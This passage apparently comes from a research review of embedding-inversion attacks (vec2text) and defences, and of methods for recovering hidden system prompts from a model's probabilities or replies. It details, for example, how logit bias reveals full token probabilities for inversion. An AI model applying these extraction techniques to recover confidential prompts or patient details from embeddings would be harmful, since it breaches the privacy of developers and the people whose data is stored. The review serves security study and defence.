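The term div h(y) adds up how strongly each output number responds to a small change in the matching input number. On average, the whole expression equals the squared distance between the denoiser's output and the clean embedding, which the attacker never sees. If the denoiser copied its input, the expression would equal dσ², the average squared size of the noise it failed to remove.

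The denoiser cut the squared error by only 29% for GTR-base and 24% for GTE. The team then trained vec2text's inverter together with the denoiser and gave the corrector denoised versions of both the target and its own guesses. The table shows the results on texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE, BLEU | GTE, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean embeddings | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
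| Vec2text trained on clean, tested on noisy | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Vec2text trained and tested on noisy | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoising attack on noisy embeddings | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

Noise therefore still has some effect, but much less than the earlier tests suggested. Varying the noise level slightly doesn't help much either, since an attack trained at 0.01 still reached a BLEU of 40 at 0.02. The team doesn't report exact match or the recovery of names, so the risk to particular details is less clear. But many real attackers would have an easier task, because they could run a public encoder themselves and train the denoiser on clean embeddings.

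In a method by Tsai and colleagues, the owner lists what to protect, such as names or diseases. A program compares the embeddings of sentences with and without those words, finds which numbers in the embedding change most, and adds more noise to them. The privacy budget ε sets the total amount of noise, and a lower ε means more noise. The table compares this method with uniform noise on a set of financial search questions, using vec2text as the attack. Leakage is the share of sensitive words that the attack recovered.

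| Privacy budget ε | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, targeted noise | Search quality, uniform noise | Search quality, targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.4% | 77.4% | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 8.5% | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Targeting the noise helps, but the owner still has to choose between weak protection and poor search. Targeting made more difference for some attributes in hospital notes. At a budget of 10, the attack recovered the patient's sex in 28% of cases with targeted noise, 43% with uniform noise and 88% with no noise.

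The method also has a differential privacy guarantee, which limits how much the published embedding can reveal about which of two texts produced it. The guarantee is loose at these budgets. With uniform noise, a budget of 10 and two embeddings 0.5 apart, one text can be up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the other to produce a given result. The protection therefore depends mostly on how well particular attacks perform. Tsai and colleagues tested vec2text and the two older attacks, but did not test an attack that removes noise.

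### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves document embeddings out of the database. For each document, a language model writes questions and search phrases that the document could answer. The database stores the embeddings of ten of these in shuffled order, and a separate table links them to the documents. An attacker who inverts an embedding gets a question or search phrase rather than the document.

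The team tested this on 32-token documents from ten search datasets, using ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. Vec2text's average score fell from 0.91 without a defence to 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with shadow queries. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to piece a document together from its questions scored 0.34. Search quality changed little on most datasets, but on one collection of arguments NDCG@10 fell from 0.41 to 0.34. The owner also has to store ten embeddings per document and run a large language model over the whole collection.

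These scores make the defence look stronger than it is. The questions have an average ROUGE-1 of about 0.28 with their documents, almost the same as the score for the text that vec2text recovered. The attack may therefore have recovered the questions very accurately, in which case the defence hid only what the questions left out. For the clinic, a stored question such as "When did Anna Weber miss her insulin?" would reveal nearly everything that mattered.

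### Secret keys, encryption and access control

Some defences use a secret key to transform every embedding while keeping the similarities between embeddings usable for search. Zhuang and colleagues suggested multiplying all embeddings by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

A secret rotation is harder to undo without the key. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tests it on embeddings that a database has marked as deleted but not yet erased. Vec2text's reconstructions from 500 rotated embeddings scored 0.07 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure of the words that two texts share in the same order. When the attacker took the key from the server's configuration files and reversed the rotation, the score rose to 0.22, about the same as with no defence. An attacker might not need the key, because mini-vec2vec finds rotations between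 sets of embeddings without any matching texts, but Dar didn't test it on this defence.

*Ghost Vectors* proposes encrypting the stored embeddings and regularly replacing the key. Destroying the old key makes anything still encrypted with it unreadable, including deleted entries that remain on disk. Encryption doesn't affect search quality if the database decrypts the embeddings before comparing them, but then an intruder on the running server may be able to read them too. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server compute similarities without decrypting anything, but it requires much more computation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists homomorphic encryption among the available defences, along with access control that adapts to the user and situation.

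Access control limits who can read the embeddings without altering them, so it doesn't reduce search quality. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends it. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models has an entry on vectors and embeddings that includes inversion as a threat. European data protection law has no special rule for embeddings, but it treats data as personal if someone could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used. An embedding would probably meet that test if anyone could use a published attack to recover a patient's name from it.

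Zhang and colleagues go further and say that giving embeddings to an outside service is equivalent to giving it the documents, which is too strong if taken literally. Their attack gets only about half the words right, vec2text often fails on long texts, and a thief with a few thousand embeddings from an unknown encoder may learn very little. The attacks discussed here are also laboratory experiments, not documented breaches.

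The advice is sound as a rule for handling data. A single recovered name or diagnosis can do harm even if the rest of the text stays hidden, and an owner can't recall embeddings that someone has already copied. Altering the embeddings is risky to rely on, because noise that stopped the attacks of 2023 gave much weaker protection against Wang and colleagues' attack in 2026. If the clinic wouldn't trust an outside company with its patient notes, it shouldn't send that company the embeddings of those notes either, and when it deletes a note, it should also delete the embedding.

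## Recovering hidden prompts from a model's outputs, from 2023 on

Developers often place a system prompt, a set of instructions, before whatever the user types, and many don't want users to read it. For example, a clinic might instruct its website's chatbot to sound friendly, recommend the flu vaccine and avoid discussing complaints. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues tried to recover such prompts from a model's output.

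### Traces of the prompt in next-token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into next-token probabilities. Llama-2 7B, an openly available model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it produces 32,000 probabilities at each step. Most are tiny and hardly affect what the model writes, but they still depend on all the preceding text.

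The team demonstrated this by taking 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, having GPT-4 replace one word near the start of each with a close synonym, and comparing Llama-2's next-token probabilities for the two versions. One measure was KL divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the swap. Because each term is multiplied by p, unlikely tokens count for almost nothing. The other measure was the number of bits that changed when the probabilities were stored at 16-bit precision, which gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones.

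As the swapped word got further from the end of the text, KL divergence could fall to zero, but many binary digits of the probabilities still differed. The swap barely affected which tokens were likely, though it still changed the probabilities of the unlikely ones. The probabilities can therefore distinguish two similar prompts. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is harder, and the team trained a model to test whether the probabilities contain enough information to do it.

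### The inverter

Like vec2text, the inverter is built on T5-base. The team took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities and split them into 42 blocks of 768, padding the last one with zeros. A small network converts each block into one vector, and T5 takes the 42 vectors as input and generates a prompt. The team trained the inverter on 2.33 million prompts of up to 64 tokens each, mostly short instructions and questions from public datasets.

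In smaller experiments on GPT-2, the inverter did much worse when given fewer numbers. When the team first compressed the probabilities into a single vector, BLEU fell from 38.5 to 4.1. It fell to 21.4 when they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which account for 98% of the total probability on average. With only the top ten tokens, BLEU was 4.6, no better than with the top one.

The team also tried repeatedly correcting a guess, as vec2text does, but it didn't help. BLEU was 58.7 after one correction and 56.4 after five, so the final method uses a single guess.

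### Inferring probabilities that an interface doesn't show

Commercial interfaces seldom return the full list of probabilities, but some let users set a logit bias, a number that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before the model picks its next token. Developers use it to make particular words more or less likely, and it can also reveal a token's probability.

Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 and "vaccine" has a probability of 0.001. The gap between their logits is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.001, or about 6.2. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so "vaccine" will appear only if the user adds a bias of more than 6.2 to its logit. The user can find that threshold by trying a bias, seeing which token appears, and halving the range of possible values each time. Repeating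 this for every token gives all the gaps, and the probabilities follow because they must add up to 1.

Ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold. At ten queries per token, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes 320,000 queries to recover one prompt. An attacker without logit bias could ask for the next token many times and count the results, but the unlikely tokens the inverter needs would almost never appear. In a simulated interface, the team found that the bias method gave useful probabilities in fewer queries than counting.

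### What the inverter recovered

The team compared the inverter with 20 handwritten requests for the model's prompt. They tested both methods on the raw version of Llama-2 7B, which continues any text it receives, and on the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They also told the chat model to keep its prompt secret.

| Target | Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
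|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Inverter | 59.2 | 77.8 | 26.6% |
| Raw model | Best request | 54.4 | 68.4 | 36.5% |
| Raw model | Average request | 14.0 | 21.3 | 5.4% |
| Chat model | Inverter | 58.3 | 75.8 | 23.4% |
| Chat model | Best request | 14.9 | 32.9 | 0% |
| Chat model | Average request | 10.2 | 25.0 | 0% |

Asking the raw model for its prompt was a better way to get an exact copy than using the inverter, though the researchers picked the best request after seeing the test results, which makes asking look more effective than it was. No request produced an exact copy from the chat model, while the inverter did almost as well as it had on the raw model. Training a model to refuse requests gives little protection against inversion, which doesn't ask the model for its prompt.

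The prompts in this test were similar to the inverter's training data. For prompts to the chat model that were less like that data, exact match fell to 8.2% on programming tasks and 6.6% on a set of conversational prompts from the AI company Anthropic. The inverter's outputs for the conversational prompts were also too long, averaging 39.5 tokens when the actual prompts averaged 17.9.

The inverter also did worse on larger versions of Llama-2. Token F1 fell from 78 on the raw 7B model to 55 on the 13B model and 53 on the 70B model, and from 76 to about 43 on the larger chat models. The team hadn't retrained the inverter for the larger models, so the drop doesn't mean that their prompts are inherently harder to recover. When the team trained a separate inverter for each of four sizes of GPT-2, the scores were nearly identical.

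In a test of personal details, the inverter correctly reproduced 76% to 87% of countries, but only 3% to 6% of first names and under 2% of last names. It turned an arithmetic problem about someone called Qahtani buying loaves of bread into one about Sally buying candy. Names were probably harder to recover because a country often determines the answer, as in a question about the capital of Uzbekistan, while a name in an arithmetic problem doesn't affect it. The training prompts also contained few personal details. Vec2text, by contrast, had recovered most of the names in its hospital-notes test.

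### Working from replies alone

Morris and colleagues concluded that the "only foolproof" protection was to return text without probabilities and set the temperature to zero. The same input then always produces the same reply, so an attacker can't estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. But a provider would also have to remove logit bias, because the logit-bias method works at temperature zero.

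Even then, a user can ask different questions. The clinic's chatbot may always give the same answer about opening hours, but it will give different answers about vaccines and what it can do, and the system prompt influences all of them. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) introduced output2prompt, a method that lets an attacker extract the prompt from such replies without needing probabilities or asking for the prompt.

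To recover a system prompt, Shmatikov and his coauthors asked the model four ordinary questions, requesting 16 descriptions of itself, 16 questions it could answer, 16 situations in which it would be useful and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. A T5 model reads the 64 short answers and writes a likely prompt. It processes each answer separately before combining them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than the square of that number. Training used at most 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one graphics processor.

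For ordinary user prompts, the team instead collected 64 random replies to the same hidden prompt. On Llama-2 chat, output2prompt recovered 21% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU score of 57 and a cosine similarity of 96.7 (100 means identical). These scores are close to those of the 2023 inverter, which needed the full list of probabilities.

Real system prompts were much harder. The team tested 29 from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customized versions of ChatGPT.

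| System prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | GPT-4o expects similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 for the study | 36.8 | 73.8 | 98.1 | 99.0% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 6.4 | 37.6 | 89.9 | 65.5% |

The inverter had trained on the first kind of prompt, all of which GPT-3.5 had written to the same specification, so it could get much of the wording right by learning GPT-3.5's style. Further training on 50 real prompts didn't improve the result.

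A cosine similarity of 90 is less impressive than it looks, because very poor reconstructions also score well on this measure. In the 2023 experiments, guesses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a BLEU of only 3 to 6 had cosine similarities of 75 to 79, so the useful part of the scale starts at about 75. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) left the measure out of *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* because they considered it saturated.

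Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that someone who wants to copy an app needs only a prompt that works similarly. But their evidence that the recovered prompts work similarly comes from having GPT-4o compare each one with the real prompt. They didn't run the prompts and compare the results.

They also never tested a temperature of zero. The system prompt attack used 0.8, and the user prompt attacks used 1.0 and 1.5. The missing test probably matters little for system prompts, since different questions would still produce different replies. For a user prompt, a temperature of zero would leave the attacker with one reply instead of 64.

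A single reply can still be enough to recover a prompt. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained an encoder to convert a reply into vectors that the target model itself can turn back into a prompt. From single replies by Llama-2 chat, they recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. In a separate test, BLEU was 35 at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1.0, so there was no sign that less randomness protects the prompt. Of 500 system prompts written by GPT-3.5, they recovered only 2 (0.4%) exactly.

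This attack requires the target model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, but it can work against services built on open models, such as some versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. Adding noise inside the model reduced the leak, but the most balanced setting also lowered the BLEU score of the model's replies by about 8%.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested temperature zero in *GPT, But Backwards*, using a model's weights to search for the input behind a given output. From 100 tokens of output text alone, they recovered 17% of random inputs of up to three tokens. When they also had the five highest logits at each step, they recovered 88%. The model had only 33 million parameters, and the text-only success rate was about 4% for inputs of up to ten tokens. The experiment shows that returning only text at temperature zero does not always prevent recovery of the input, but it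 is weak evidence about long prompts to large models.

The newest method, from July 2026, also works from one reply and doesn't need the weights. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. For training data, they had the target model generate text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed those texts. After further training on 400 real prompts and their replies, this backwards model could read a reply from end to start and then generate the prompt that came before it.

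On 100 test prompts to a small Qwen model, this gave a BLEU of 63, compared with 41 for the best version of output2prompt. The team also gave the recovered prompts back to the model, and the new replies scored a BLEU of 65 against the original replies. This is better evidence that a recovered prompt works than another model's assessment. On replies from Llama-2 chat, however, BLEU was only 17.

The paper also reports an exact-match score of 64.8, which can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. Each perfectly recovered prompt would have a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 would be at least 64.8, but the paper reports 63.6. The exact-match score must measure something else, so it can't be compared with the exact-match figures of other studies.

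### Using the probabilities from a whole reply

The 2023 inverter used the probabilities from a single step, although a model produces a new set for every token it writes. Nazir and colleagues, a team that includes Morris but not Shmatikov, developed a method called PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences) that uses many steps at once.

It relies on a fact about how language models compute their output. Just before choosing a token, the model has condensed the text into a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. Each token i has its own fixed list of weights wᵢ, and its logit is the dot product wᵢ·h. Its probability is pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(wⱼ·h) over all tokens j. For any two tokens i and k, Z cancels:

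log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ)·h

Each difference is thus a fixed weighted sum of the D numbers in h. About D of these differences normally contain the same information as the full list of probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team estimates that an attacker would need around 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would require fewer probabilities than one step did with the 2023 method.

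The inverter reads one compressed list for each step. The extra steps help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as they answer, and some details affect only later parts of the output. The table shows exact match on Llama-2 chat, with PILS trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 in the last column.

| Test prompts | 2023 inverter | output2prompt | PILS, one step | PILS, 64 steps |
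|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 23.4% | 21.1% | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Programming tasks | 8.2% | 16.9% | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversational prompts | 6.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, PILS is no better overall than the earlier inverter, so the improvement comes from the additional steps. The largest gain was on programming tasks, where recovery rose from 17% to 60%, but it didn't carry over to conversational prompts. The newer Llama 3 was harder to invert, and a version of PILS tested with 32 steps recovered 22% of the programming tasks.

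System prompts remained difficult to recover. On prompts from the GPT Store, PILS reached a BLEU score of 10.8, compared with 6.3 for output2prompt on the same model. Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that discourages models from revealing these prompts. The inverter's own training probably matters too. It had been trained on user instructions, and its score rose to 16.4 after further training on 50 system prompts.

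PILS also transfers to other models less well than output2prompt does. A PILS inverter trained on Llama-2 had a token F1 of 38 on a model from Mistral, compared with 61 for output2prompt. An attacker who can't train on the target model may therefore do better with its ordinary replies than with its probabilities.

### What interfaces reveal

Skapars and colleagues list OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek as offering token probabilities through their APIs. These APIs typically return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which is far too few for the 2023 inverter. An API that also supports logit bias poses a larger risk, because an attacker can use it to work out the remaining probabilities. Nazir and colleagues described OpenAI's API as allowing this in 2025. They noted that some providers had begun to withdraw logit bias, which blocks their attack but also takes a useful feature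 away from developers.

Ordinary chatbot users usually can't see the model's probabilities or set logit bias, so the results relevant to them are from attacks that use only text replies. On real system prompts, these attacks have recovered the general purpose much more reliably than the wording.

### Whether system prompts should be secret

Morris and colleagues see a conflict between legitimate interests in protecting prompts and in disclosing them. Prompts can be commercially valuable or contain personal information, but hiding them makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate and regulate the systems that people rely on. The team presents its work as a step towards wider access.

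Zhang and colleagues conclude that "LLM prompts should not be seen as secrets." They advise against putting confidential information in any prompt that produces public output, or relying on a secret prompt to stop others from copying an app. This advice holds despite the low scores on real system prompts, because a developer can't know which attack someone will try, and a partial reconstruction may be all a competitor needs. If the clinic's system prompt contained a password or a patient's name, the safe fix would be to remove it.

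Some developers have published their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in 2024. xAI published Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to the prompt made the chatbot bring up racial politics in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Inversion is a poor substitute for publishing a prompt, because it can only recover instructions that affect the replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes a model act as a historian unless the user types a particular keyword, which makes it act as a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instruction. Similarly, an outsider who asked a clinic's chatbot about opening hours and vaccines would probably never discover an instruction to avoid discussing complaints.
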